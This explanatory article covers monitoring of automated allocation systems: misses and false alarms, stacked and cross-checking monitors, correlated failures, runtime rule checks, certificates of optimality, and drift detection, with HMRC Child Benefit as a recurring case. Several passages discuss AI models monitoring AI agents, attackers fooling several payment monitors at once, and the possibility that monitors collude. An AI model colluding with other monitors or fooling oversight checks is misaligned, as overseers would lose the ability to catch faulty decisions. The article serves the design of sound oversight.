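# Independent monitors for automated allocation decisions: detecting drift and rule violations, and how the checks fail together

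## What does it mean for several monitors to watch a system that allocates resources?

Public bodies and companies now use automated systems, here called *allocators*, to decide or recommend who gets a limited resource, such as a housing grant, a hospital bed, computing capacity or a benefit payment. A *monitor* is a program, an AI model, a person or an institution that judges the allocator's decisions and can raise an alarm about them. Because any monitor makes mistakes, designers often propose using several to watch the same allocator, and sometimes having them check one another. If one monitor misses a wrong decision, another may still catch it. How much protection this adds depends largely on whether the monitors make their mistakes on different cases, which is hard to arrange.

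### Allocation and how it goes wrong

An *allocation decision* gives, refuses, ranks or withdraws a limited resource. *Promoting Fair Online Resource Allocation with Indivisible Units* (2026) models a relief agency that must make K medical kits last T days. The agency must decide each request on arrival, without knowing what requests will come later. It may fill a request in part, but it may not hand out more than K kits in total. That limit is a *constraint*, a stated rule that every allocation must satisfy. Eligibility rules and priority orders are also constraints. A monitor can check whether the agency stayed within the limit without judging whether it used the kits well. The paper measures fairness separately, by how much of each group's demand the agency meets, and an agency could stay within the limit every day and still serve one relief zone badly.

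*Misallocation* covers any allocation that breaks a constraint or departs from the scheme's stated purpose. A common example is the improper payment, which an agency should not have made or made in the wrong amount. *Payment Integrity* (2026), an overview by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that 15 federal agencies estimated about $186 billion in improper payments for fiscal year 2025, about 82% of it overpayments. A wrongful refusal is also misallocation, but it falls outside that definition because it produces no payment. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a case in which a ration shop denied food on the basis of Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system, and no identifiable person bore effective responsibility for the denial.

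*Drift* is a gradual change, in the allocator's decisions or in the people and conditions it deals with, away from a reference state. Someone has to write that reference down. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of AI agents on long tasks, identifies drift by divergence from an explicit goal, plan or policy. In UK Child Benefit, claimants' circumstances change while the allocator stays the same. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority that pays the benefit, can accept a claim for a newborn and have no further contact with the family until the child turns 16, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). Meanwhile, some families move abroad and some households split up. HMRC estimated overpayments at £270 million in 2024-25, or 2.0% of Child Benefit spending. Most of this came from changes that claimants had not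 reported, so many of the overpayments followed from a decision that was correct when HMRC made it.

An *intervention* changes an existing state of affairs, and it is unjustified when that state of affairs was in order. HMRC's enquiries into this kind of drift are an everyday example. Between August and October 2025, HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries into Child Benefit claimants whose travel records suggested that they had left the country, and it suspended each payment at once. By April 2026, it had confirmed 59% of the claims, roughly 14,000, as eligible, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*. Suspending a payment pending enquiry can be defensible even if the claimant turns out to be eligible, and HMRC defended its suspensions on the grounds that 61% of enquiries in its pilot had found the claimant ineligible.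 The auditors made the narrower complaint that HMRC had suspended more eligible claimants than it needed to, because after the pilot it dropped an upfront check of payroll records that had cleared 12% of the matches before anyone lost money.

### Misses and false alarms

Consider a city whose automated system decides 10,000 emergency housing grants a month and can suspend grants that the city already pays. Of these decisions 100 are wrong. Some give money to applicants who fail the rules, and others refuse or cut off households that meet them. Each monitor over the system misses 10% of the wrong decisions and flags 2% of the right ones. For a single monitor, a month then looks like this:

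| | Monitor flags | Monitor passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 90 | 10 (misses) | 100 |
| Right decisions | 198 (false alarms) | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| All decisions | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

Even with a false alarm rate of 2%, most flags are mistaken because right decisions outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1. Of the 288 flags, 198 (69%) are on correct decisions. An office that treated a flag as proof would harm more people than the allocator's own errors do.

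When a monitor misses a wrong decision, that decision stands. A false alarm puts a household with a sound claim under suspicion, and whether the household suffers for it depends on what the monitor has the power to do. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) calls an approval rule safe if it never lets a bad action through and live if it never blocks a good one. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a monitor can avoid all misses by flagging everything or all false alarms by flagging nothing. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the overseer gathers cues until the evidence warrants stepping in. If the city lowers that threshold, it gets fewer misses but more false alarms. To reduce both, it needs better evidence or a better reading of the evidence it has.

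The city example assumes that somebody knows which 100 decisions are wrong. For real systems in use, correct answers are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable", according to research cited in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards institute NIST.

### What a monitor sees and what it may do

A monitor can read the inputs to a decision, the decision itself, or its outcome. For a city's housing grants, these would be the application file with its payslips and tenancy papers, the log of grants, refusals and suspensions, and a record of whether the household had a home three months later. A monitor with only the log can compare the month's spending with the budget, but it cannot detect a forged payslip. A monitor with the file can repeat the eligibility test, but false information in the file can make its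 result wrong too. Outcome records would resolve many disputes about the decisions, but they are available only after the money has been spent.

Summary figures can also hide large changes. Between HMRC's pilot and its rollout, the period of travel that the Home Office searched for absences grew from the last 12 months to the last five years, which nobody had planned. The National Audit Office reports that HMRC did not notice at first because the share of claimants who matched had stayed about the same.

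When the allocator is an AI model, monitors can also watch how it works. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists a model's internal activations (the values it computes as it runs), the reasoning it writes out as it works, its actions on the outside world and its messages to other AI systems. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitors that read the written reasoning are better at detection than monitors that see only the actions.

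A monitor may have the power to record, alert, pause or reverse. In the city, recording means adding a line to an audit file, and alerting means sending a message to a caseworker. A pause either holds back a new grant or suspends one in payment, and only a suspension takes away money the household already lives on. A reversal overturns the allocator's decision. A monitor that can pause or reverse decisions can itself intervene without justification, and its 198 false alarms a month become 198 households with a delayed, suspended or overturned decision. Formal authority is not enough for using any of these powers. Gaube and colleagues point out that an overseer must also understand when to act and have enough control over the system to carry the action out.

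Monitors also differ in when they act. Zanolini's return a verdict before a payment runs, while others check the record afterwards, when they can limit the damage but not prevent it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the usual labels for human monitors: a person *in the loop* approves each decision, a person *on the loop* watches and steps in on exceptions, and a person *over the loop* sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance.

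### Why many monitors are now AI models

At ten minutes a file, having one person read each of the city's 10,000 monthly decisions would take some 1,670 hours a month, or about eleven full-time caseworkers. A second human check of every file would double that. The city might be able to afford one check, but Child Benefit goes to around 6.9 million families, and spending ten minutes on each would occupy more than 600 staff for a year. If an AI monitor reads all the city's files and people read only those it flags, they have 288 files to read each month, which takes 48 hours. Rao and colleagues also cite the worry that people cannot keep up with live monitoring at scale. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) notes that AI companies, third-party organisations and governments already use AI models to track the behaviour of AI systems.

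Human reviewers also miss things. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a controlled study in which 36 participants oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident but missed silent defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would have exposed the fault. The paper also cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points when they worked alone. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. An allocator's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much human review it will need.

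### Side by side, stacked, or checking one another

Monitors work in parallel when each judges the allocator's decisions directly and a *voting rule*, such as "alarm if two of three flag it", combines their verdicts. In Zanolini's example, an AI agent proposes to pay a supplier's invoice, and three models check the payment, one against the invoice, another against the company's vendor record and the last against the supplier's portal. A forged invoice then fools only the model that reads it, and the other two can catch the fraud. Choosing how many models must flag a payment before it is stopped takes arithmetic as well as caution.

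In a stack, each monitor watches the one below. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes a simple version at the leading AI companies, where a model reads transcripts of what AI agents have done and flags suspicious activity, and human reviewers then judge the flagged cases. If the city's reviewers see only flagged cases, as in this design, they can dismiss the 198 false alarms but cannot catch the 10 misses. Gaube and colleagues call for at least three layers of human oversight that examine the underlying task as well as exchange reports. A real-time layer corrects single outputs, as when a hospital radiologist corrects one report. A systemic layer studies behaviour in aggregate, as when a developer looks for drift across many scans, and may retrain the model. A compliance layer enforces legal and contractual duties.

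Monitors at higher layers usually see less of the individual case. When the Child Benefit suspensions went wrong, HMRC's internal audit reviewed the scheme, and then the National Audit Office investigated from outside. The National Audit Office examined how HMRC had designed, governed and run the exercise, without looking at individual claims. This let it trace the harm to a staffing decision that no check of single files would have revealed.

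Monitors can also check one another without a hierarchy. In the city, monitor A would reassess from scratch a sample of the decisions that monitor B had passed, and B would do the same for A. This can expose a monitor that has stopped flagging anything or begun to flag everything, even one that would have been at the top of a hierarchy. But monitors could collude, and Zanolini mentions oversight designs that withhold signals they could use to do so. Gaube and colleagues examined the case of a hiring system with two designated overseers and found a risk that responsibility would be so diffuse that neither clearly held it.

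### What it means to fail independently

Two monitors fail *independently* when knowing that one missed a wrong decision doesn't change the probability that the other missed it too. If monitors A and B each miss 10 of the city system's 100 wrong decisions and fail independently, B will miss about one of the ten that A misses. If they share a weakness, B may miss five of those ten, or all ten, while its overall miss rate is still 10%. Their separate miss rates therefore can't show whether they fail independently. Frequent agreement doesn't rule out independence, since two competent monitors will both correctly pass most of the 9,900 right decisions. False alarms need a separate test because monitors that miss different cases may still wrongly flag the same households.

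Running systems on separate machines does not make them independent. On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) reports that both its inertial reference systems, which measure a launcher's attitude and movement, failed simultaneously. One was active and the other was on standby as a backup. According to extracts from the inquiry report at Universität Bielefeld, the backup's computer stopped when a value related to horizontal velocity exceeded a limit in its software. The active unit, which had identical hardware and software, failed for the same reason about 0.05 seconds later.

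Using monitors from separate builders is a better precaution, but it is still not sufficient. Zanolini ran twelve small AI models from four families as payment monitors, with each family reading each of three sources of evidence. The monitors that attackers could fool together into approving a fraud were grouped by the source they read, not by model family. Zanolini therefore counts three monitors that read the same document as one.

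In nuclear engineering, the glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines a *common cause failure* as the failure of two or more components due to a single event or cause, and a *common-mode failure* as one in which they also fail in the same manner. Several monitors that all pass the same wrong refusal because of a shared cause are an example of common-mode failure. The glossary's remedy is *diversity*, deliberate difference in such things as working principles, design teams, manufacturers and physical methods, but this only reduces the possibility of common cause failure. Two vendors could write the city's monitors in different programming languages, run them on different servers and still look up every applicant's income in the same payroll database. If that database lags a month behind, it will still show wages for a tenant who lost a job last week, and both monitors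 will pass the wrong refusal.

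## How can a monitor tell that an allocation breaks a rule?

Some wrong decisions break a written rule, and a monitor can find those by calculation. It needs a record of what the allocator did and the rule in a form that a computer can test. This costs far less than having people read files, and it always gives the same result for the same record. Most of the difficulty is in turning the rule, as an official wrote it, into a test.

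### From a sentence to a test

Suppose the city pays an emergency housing grant to any household with a monthly income below £2,000 and no safe place to live. A program can check the income condition by comparing a number in the application file with 2,000, but the city must first decide whose income counts, whether to measure it before or after tax, and which month to use. Whether a household has no safe place to live is a caseworker's judgement, so a program can test only whether the caseworker has recorded that finding.

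Many written rules combine a condition that a monitor can check from records with one that requires judgment. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (2011) formalises a privacy policy that requires an organisation to answer a person's request for her own records "at the earliest feasible time" and within 30 days. A monitor can check the 30-day limit by comparing two timestamps, but it can't tell from timestamps whether an earlier answer was feasible.

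A rule may also need separate tests for wrongful payments and wrongful refusals. The test "every household that receives a grant qualifies for it" catches payments to households that fail the rules, but it misses every wrongful refusal, because a refused household receives nothing. To catch refusals, the city also needs the test "every household that qualifies receives a grant", with an exception for months when the money runs out. A city worried mainly about fraud could easily write only the first test.

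### Budgets and priority orders

Each grant can pass the eligibility test while the grants together exceed the budget. A monitor detects this by keeping a running total and raising an alarm at the grant that would cross the limit. That grant may be correct, and the mistake may be an overpayment made weeks earlier, which the monitor cannot identify from the total.

Checking a priority order requires comparing households. The rule might be that no household refused for lack of money may rank above one that received a grant. If the allocator pays 5,000 households and refuses 5,000 for lack of money, there are 25 million pairs, but the monitor needs to compare only the lowest-ranked household that received a grant with the highest-ranked household refused for lack of money. If that pair is in the right order, so is every other pair. Otherwise, the monitor can show the pair to a caseworker as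 evidence. The city still has to specify which applications belong to the same batch, since the monitor could otherwise flag a violation when a household simply applied after the money ran out.

### Rules about time

Other rules concern what happens after a decision, such as "a caseworker must review every suspended grant within ten days". Checking such rules is a form of *runtime verification*, which *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines as checking whether a run of a system satisfies or violates a given property. A run is the system's sequence of states or actions. Model checking, an older technique, examines every run that a model of the system allows. Runtime verification examines only what the system actually did, so it also works on an allocator whose inner workings nobody can inspect.

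Engineers often write these properties in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. The review rule becomes:

G (suspend ⇒ F[0,10] review)

G means "at every moment", the arrow means "if this happens, then", and F[0,10] means "at some point from now until ten days from now". The whole formula means that whenever the city suspends a grant, a review follows within ten days. A working version must add "for every grant", so that a review of one household's grant does not count as a review of another's.

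Suppose the city must review every suspended grant within ten days. If it suspends a grant on 3 March, a review on 9 March satisfies the rule for that grant. If 13 March passes without a review, the city has broken the rule, and a later review cannot change that. Until the review takes place or the deadline passes, the monitor cannot tell whether the city will comply. Leucker and Schallhart therefore argue that a monitor needs at least three verdicts: true, false and inconclusive. For the rule as a whole, the monitor can never return "true" while the scheme keeps running, because the city might miss the review of the next grant it suspends.

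The rule needs its deadline. If it required only that every suspended grant get a review eventually, no monitor could ever report that the city had broken it, because the review might still come later. *A Theory of (Linear-Time) Timed Monitors* (Amara, Bernardi and colleagues, 2025) discusses a formula of the same form without the time limit.

*The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) describes a program that checks event logs against rules of this kind. In one example, no user may withdraw more than $10,000 in 30 days. Alice withdraws $6,000 on day 10 and again on day 30. Charlie withdraws $2,000 on day 20 and $9,000 on day 60. MonPoly reports Alice, with her total of $12,000 and the day she reached it. It does not report Charlie, because his two withdrawals are 40 days apart. MonPoly searches for violations, in this case a user and a day with too high a total,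 so each match includes the details someone needs to investigate it.

A monitor can report less about a violation when the violation is that something didn't happen. In another of their examples, a manager must approve every published report within six days. If nobody does, the tool can identify the report but not a responsible manager, because no particular manager caused the violation. Likewise, the city's monitor could identify a grant that nobody reviewed, but not the caseworker who should have reviewed it. The number of events is seldom an obstacle. In a project with Google, the tool checked logs of more than 26 billion events by splitting them into slices, and the city makes only 10,000 decisions a month.

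An incomplete log is a more serious problem. In *Runtime Verification with Rational Multi-Monitors*, Catta, Ferrando and Malvone give the example of a smart home in which the coffee machine must start once the tenants are up and in the bathroom. One monitor receives data from the motion sensors but not from the kitchen. An ordinary monitor with only that data reports a violation even though the machine is running, because its record doesn't show the machine starting. Their version returns a verdict that leaves open whether the rule was broken. Similarly, if the city's appeals office kept its reviews in a separate database, an ordinary monitor without access to it would report completed reviews as missing.

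### Proving that an allocation is the best one

An allocation can satisfy every limit and still waste the resource. Suppose the city has 100 empty flats and enough support workers for 60 families. Its policy gives 3 points for each family housed and 2 for each single person, and requires the highest possible total. With x families and y single people, this means maximising 3x + 2y subject to x + y ≤ 100, x ≤ 60, x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0. The allocator proposes 60 families and 40 single people, which scores 260.

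A monitor can quickly check that this plan respects both limits, but confirming that no other plan scores higher is harder. The monitor could solve the whole problem again, but it would then need its own allocator, which might also have faults.

A *certifying algorithm* avoids the second calculation. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) defines it as an algorithm that outputs a certificate, or witness, with each answer. The witness proves that this particular answer is correct, and a small separate program, the *checker*, can verify the proof.

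For the flats, the witness is a pair of prices: 2 points for a flat and 1 point for a place with a support worker. A family uses one of each, so it costs 3 points, exactly what it scores. A single person uses only a flat, which costs 2 points and scores 2. No plan can therefore score more than the total price of everything the city has to give out. That total is 100·2 + 60·1 = 260, and the proposed plan reaches it. In algebra:

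3x + 2y = 2(x + y) + 1·x ≤ 2·100 + 1·60 = 260

Suppose the allocator instead proposes 40 families and 60 single people. This plan fills every flat and respects both limits, but it scores only 240. To prove it optimal, the allocator would need prices that add up to 240 over the 100 flats and 60 support places while still covering the 3 points for a family and the 2 for a single person. No such prices exist, because any prices that cover those scores add up to at least the score of every possible plan, and one plan scores 260. The allocator could bring the total down to 240 by cutting the price of a support place to two-thirds of a point. But the prices for a family would then add up to only 2⅔ points, less than the 3 it scores, so the checker would reject the proof.

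Mathematicians call this relationship *linear programming duality* and the prices *dual prices*. It holds for any number of resources and kinds of household, as long as scores and limits simply add up. The allocator has to search a vast number of possible plans, while the checker only multiplies, adds and compares. The checker also doesn't depend on how the allocator found the plan or the prices. McConnell and colleagues point out that certificates protect against incorrect algorithms as well as incorrect programs. If the allocator were an AI model that produced no prices, separate software could compute them and the same test would apply.

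The idea is ancient, but a bug led the makers of LEDA, a widely used library of algorithms, to adopt it as a design principle. LEDA had a program that decided whether a network could be drawn on paper without crossing lines. In 1993 a researcher sent Mehlhorn and Näher, who worked on the library, a network that the program had declared impossible to draw this way, along with a drawing of it with no crossings. The drawing showed at once that the answer was wrong, but they took some days to find the fault. They concluded that a program should justify its answers in a form that its users can easily check.

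The checker could be faulty too. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) notes that an error goes unnoticed only if the main program gives a wrong answer and the checker fails to spot the invalid certificate. Because checkers are small, proving them correct is sometimes feasible, and *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) develops a method for doing so.

A plan can be good even if its certificate is rejected. If the allocator proposed the best plan for the flats but quoted a price of 2 for a support place, the prices would total 320 and the proof would fail. Rounding can also make the proof fail, because commercial solvers work with approximate numbers and the two totals may differ slightly. As a remedy, McConnell and colleagues describe taking from the solver only the list of limits that the plan uses up, then recomputing the plan and the prices in exact fractions.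 The plan for the flats uses up both limits, so x + y = 100 and x = 60, which gives the same plan.

Indivisible goods cause a deeper difficulty. The proof for the flats works because the best plan happens to use whole households. In other problems, the best plan in whole units scores less than the best plan with fractions, so no prices give a bound equal to its score. McConnell and colleagues give a route-planning example in which the cheapest tour costs 10 but the bound is 9. The certificate therefore shows only that the tour is within one unit of the cheapest. Timing also matters, because a relief agency that must answer each request for medical kits as it arrives may decide sensibly every day and still fall short of the best plan someone could draw up at the end of the month.

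### Conditions for suspending a grant

The same methods can restrict interventions. Suppose the city suspends grants to households that appear to have moved away. It could write four rules:

| Rule | What the monitor looks for in the log | Earliest point at which it can report a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | A payroll check on the same household within the past seven days that found no local job | Before the suspension |
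| Notice | A letter sent at least 30 days earlier, with no reply since | Before the suspension |
| Limit | Fewer than 50 grants already under suspension | Before the suspension |
| Review | A review by a caseworker within ten days | Ten days after the suspension |

The evidence, notice and limit rules are *preconditions*. They refer only to the past and present, so a monitor with the power to pause can stop a suspension before the household loses any money. The review rule refers to the future, so the monitor can report a breach only after the household has gone ten days without its grant.

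Software for AI agents already enforces preconditions of this kind. *Maris* (2025) describes a system that enforces privacy policies on groups of agents. One of its rules requires an agent to have queried a database in the hour before it sends outreach messages. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) turns data-protection principles into similar tests. In its example, the monitor blocks an agent's ninth action, which would use personal data for marketing, because the first eight actions include no consent to marketing. Under these tests, later events, such as obtaining consent, cannot make an earlier violation compliant.

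HMRC's Child Benefit suspensions show the harm a missing precondition can do. According to the National Audit Office, staff decided to drop the upfront payroll check at a workshop in May 2025. Neither the cross-government board that had approved the data sharing nor the agreement with the Home Office required HMRC to tell anyone about the change. When HMRC brought back a simplified check that autumn, it cleared 5,327 (22%) of the 23,794 claimants whose payments had already been suspended. The later check was less rigorous than the original and favoured the claimant, so some of the 5,327 may not have been eligible. Still, a rule requiring the check before any suspension would have spared most of them. HMRC told the auditors that staff had suspended the payments by hand, without automated decision-making. A precondition can apply to people as well as software if the payment system blocks any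 suspension that lacks the required log entry.

For its second rollout, which began in March 2026, HMRC restored the payroll check and gave claimants at least a month to respond before it suspended anything. It also capped new enquiries at 50 a week, later raising the cap to about 100. A cap limits how many families can be wrongly investigated each week, even when every other check fails. In the week of 20 October 2025, HMRC had opened 5,240 enquiries. If 59% of them concerned eligible families, as in the first rollout overall, HMRC wrongly investigated about 3,100 families that week. At 50 enquiries a week, the figure would be about 30.

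A weekly limit does not control how many payments are suspended at once. If the city suspended 50 grants a week and its reviews stalled, 650 households would have no grant after 13 weeks. The limit in the table would stop new suspensions until caseworkers had cleared some of the old ones. Either limit also delays the discovery of real errors. HMRC had expected to save £128 million in the first year but estimates savings of £60 million from the first rollout, partly because it completed fewer enquiries than planned.

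### What a rule check cannot see

A rule check relies on the record being true, so it can pass a decision based on false data. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data* reports that travel data showed a mother taking a flight, though she was in hospital with sepsis and never checked in. The data came mainly from information that passengers give before they travel, so it included people who then stayed at home. In the first rollout it also covered only flights, so a family that flew out of Northern Ireland and came back through Dublin and over the land border could appear never to have returned. A monitor enforcing "suspend only if the travel record shows a long absence" would have passed all these suspensions. Checking a second source helps, but the payroll system could not have cleared a parent with a false travel record who was self-employed, because it covers no self-employed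 people.

A badly written rule also produces verdicts that look certain but are wrong. When the search for absences grew from 12 months to five years, HMRC's enquiries began to include parents whose child was born after the absence. The dates were correct, but no rule compared them with the child's date of birth until HMRC added one for the second rollout. An error in the formula can also make a monitor miss a violation. Basin and colleagues explain that the logic behind MonPoly treats two identical entries as one unless the formula distinguishes between them. Without that distinction in the withdrawal rule, Alice's two withdrawals of $6,000 would have counted as one, and the tool would have found no violation. Similarly, the proof for the flats shows that 260 is the highest score, but it assumes that housing a family is worth 3 points and housing a single person 2.

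A decision can obey every rule and still defeat the purpose of the scheme. For example, a caseworker can satisfy the ten-day rule by opening each file on the ninth day and closing it a minute later. A gradual rise in refusals for one district may also break no rule, and a monitor needs statistics to notice it. The city could use an AI model to judge whether decisions serve the scheme's purpose, but it would have to measure how much this adds to the rule checks.

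HMRC's letters are a real example. In the first rollout, HMRC asked claimants for evidence of residence and gave them a month to reply, so a monitor checking that each family had a chance to respond would have raised no alarm. But HMRC had not tested the form on anyone, and it ran to 14 pages and 73 questions for claimants who had travelled to the European Economic Area, which HMRC believes was most of the group. Claimants who did not reply lost their benefit, so an eligible parent who gave up on the form could have lost it even though every step in the log complied with the rule.

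## How can a monitor tell that allocations are drifting?

A slow rise in one district's refusals may not break any rule. To detect it, a monitor has to compare many decisions with a reference, such as the district's refusal rate last year. The comparison shows that something has changed, but often not what. Different households may be applying, or the same kinds of household may now need more help. The allocator or the monitor itself may also have changed.

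### Four kinds of drift

Each kind of drift shows up in different data:

| What has drifted | Example | Data that reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The applicants | A factory closes and more households on low incomes apply | Application files from now and from a reference period |
| The link between their features and their needs | Rents rise, so an income that used to cover the rent no longer does | Outcomes, such as whether similar households kept their homes |
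| The allocator | The supplier updates the model | The current version's decisions on a fixed set of old applications |
| The monitor | An update makes an AI monitor more lenient | The monitor's current verdicts on old decisions that people have already judged |

*Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* gives the usual names for the first two rows, *dataset drift* for a change in the inputs and *concept drift* for a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome. Concept drift is hard to detect because the application files can look the same as before. It can also leave part of a model's performance intact. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) describes a credit model that still ranks cases well although its predicted probabilities are no longer accurate. An allocator with this fault would still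 rank the households at greatest risk first. But if the city paid every household with a predicted risk above 30% and the model underestimated risk, some households in need would not be paid.

To test the allocator separately, the city can run each new version on the same old applications. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, measures the drift between version t and the next as

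D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)]

where g_t(x) is version t's decision on case x. D is therefore the share of cases on which the two versions decide differently. Suppose the new version refuses 15 of 1,000 old applicants whom the old version paid, and pays 15 whom the old version refused. The refusal rate is the same, but D is 3%, and the city has 30 files to inspect. Some of the changes may be improvements. D also misses changes within one type of decision, such as smaller grants to the same households.

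### Adding up small deviations

The *cumulative sum* method, or CUSUM, detects small changes that persist. Each week, the monitor calculates

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − μ − k)

Here x_t is the refusal rate in week t, μ is the normal rate and k is an allowance for chance. The sum S starts at zero, and the monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. S rises only in weeks when the refusal rate is more than k above normal. Because S never falls below zero, a run of low weeks can't offset a later rise.

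Suppose a district decides 400 applications a week and normally refuses 20% of them. Chance alone moves the weekly rate up and down with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, since √(0.2 × 0.8 / 400) = 0.02. The city wants to detect a rise of 2 points quickly. The usual choice for k is half the change of interest, so k is 1 point, and the city sets h at five standard deviations, or 10 points. Each week, the monitor then subtracts 21 from the rate and adds the result to the sum. After week 3, a model update raises the underlying refusal rate to 22%:

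| Week | Refusal rate (%) | Rate minus 21 | Sum S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 20.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 22.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 21.0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 23.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 7 | 22.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 20.5 | −0.5 | 4.5 |
| 9 | 23.0 | 2.0 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 22.5 | 1.5 | 8.0 |
| 11 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 8.5 |
| 12 | 23.0 | 2.0 | 10.5 (alarm) |

The alarm comes in the ninth week after the update. The sum was last at zero in week 3, so the city should look for something that changed around then. The city can also use the sum to estimate the new refusal rate as 21 + 10.5/9, or about 22.2%.

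The older *Shewhart chart* tests each week separately and raises an alarm if the rate is more than three standard deviations from normal, which here means above 26% or below 14%. None of the twelve weeks comes close. An online statistics text, *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, gives the average number of observations before each chart raises an alarm. For the district, its figures translate as follows:

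| True refusal rate | Shewhart chart | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (no change) | 370 weeks | 465 weeks |
| 21% | 155 weeks | 38 weeks |
| 22% | 44 weeks | 10 weeks |
| 26% | 2.0 weeks | 2.6 weeks |

Any alarm raised when the refusal rate hasn't changed is false, so CUSUM raises fewer false alarms, and it still detects the 2-point rise about four times as fast as the Shewhart chart. At 22%, the district refuses eight more households a week, which adds up to an average of about 83 extra refusals before CUSUM raises an alarm and about 351 before the Shewhart chart does. The Shewhart chart detects large jumps slightly faster, and monitors often run both.

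Both charts in this comparison detect falls as well as rises, so CUSUM needs a second sum. Tables from the statistical software company SAS confirm the CUSUM figures. They also show that a single sum for rises, like the district's, goes 931 weeks on average between false alarms and still takes about 10 weeks to detect the 2-point rise. A city running one such sum for each of 20 districts would get a false alarm about every 47 weeks. All these figures assume that weekly rates vary independently around a known average. If refusals run high for several weeks every winter, false alarms will be more frequent.

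### Baselines that move

The city also has to decide how to set μ. Refreshing it every month seems sensible, because rents and seasons change. But suppose the district's refusal rate rises by half a point every month. Ignoring chance variation, the monitor would have these figures to work with:

| Month | Refusal rate | Points above last month | Points above the original 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.5% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
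| 6 | 23% | 0.5 | 3 |
| 12 | 26% | 0.5 | 6 |
| 24 | 32% | 0.5 | 12 |

If μ is the previous month's refusal rate, each week's rate is only half a point above it. That is less than the allowance of 1 point, so the sum stays at zero for the full two years, even though by the end the district refuses 48 more of every 400 applicants than it did at the start. If μ stays at 20%, the sum starts to grow in the third month and passes 10 in the fifth.

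A fixed baseline also triggers alarms about changes the city intended, such as a stricter income limit. After such a change, the city needs a new baseline. If an official has to approve the new baseline and the city keeps the old one, anyone can still measure how far decisions have moved since the scheme began.

### Comparing whole distributions

An average can stay the same while the cases it summarizes change. The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* compares whole distributions instead. To apply it to applicants' incomes, the monitor calculates the share of applicants below a given income level in the reference period and the share below it this week. It repeats this for every income level and keeps the largest gap between the two shares.

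Suppose that in the reference period 20% of applicants earned less than £800 a month, 50% less than £1,200 and 80% less than £1,600. This week, the shares are 32%, 50% and 68%. More applicants now have very low or fairly high incomes, so the average could still be £1,200, but the gap between the two periods at £800 is 12 points. With 400 applicants this week and 10,000 in the reference period, chance alone produces a gap of more than about 7 points in one week out of 20.

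One false alarm in 20 weeks is a lot for a weekly check, and a monitor that tests many features separately will have more. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, measured false alarms for five detectors over 30 simulated days, using a standard dataset on adults' incomes. With no drift and 50 cases a day, the Population Stability Index, which sorts values into bins and compares the share in each, raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 200 cases a day, it raised an alarm on 1.6 days on average, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test did so on 0.2. When Singh gradually shifted people's ages, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected the largest shifts on up to 90% of days. The paper's tables show the same false alarm counts with and without stricter thresholds, although Singh concludes that stricter thresholds greatly reduce false alarms.

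*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) can compare many features at once. It measures whether cases from the same period resemble one another more than they resemble cases from the other period. In Singh's tests, MMD with default settings almost never detected the drift. However, *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) found that in hospital data MMD worked best when applied to a model's predictions. A city would therefore have to try several detectors on its own data, adding artificial shifts of the size it wants to detect. It could also combine methods, as *A Comprehensive Drift-Adaptive Framework for Sustaining Model Performance in COVID-19 Detection* did by using a form of CUSUM to add up relative increases in MMD.

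### Outcomes that arrive late

If the city checks whether households still have a home after three months, it will make another 30,000 decisions before it sees the first results of a faulty update. Subasri and colleagues had a similar problem with a model that predicts deaths in hospital. They argued that waiting for the model's accuracy to fall was impractical and monitored the data without using outcomes.

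Their study simulated deployment on the records of 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals. The monitor detected shifts when one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests. Because of these shifts, the probability that the model ranked a patient who died above one who survived fell by 12 percentage points among patients with respiratory disease. The monitor detected no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive version of another test. It also detected none for the COVID-19 pandemic as a whole, but it did detect shifts in April 2020, during the first wave. Retraining the model after such alarms improved its performance during the pandemic.

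A shift in the inputs is only indirect evidence of harm, and concept drift may not change the inputs. The city can use input data for early warnings, but it needs outcomes to find out whether the allocator still identifies the right households.

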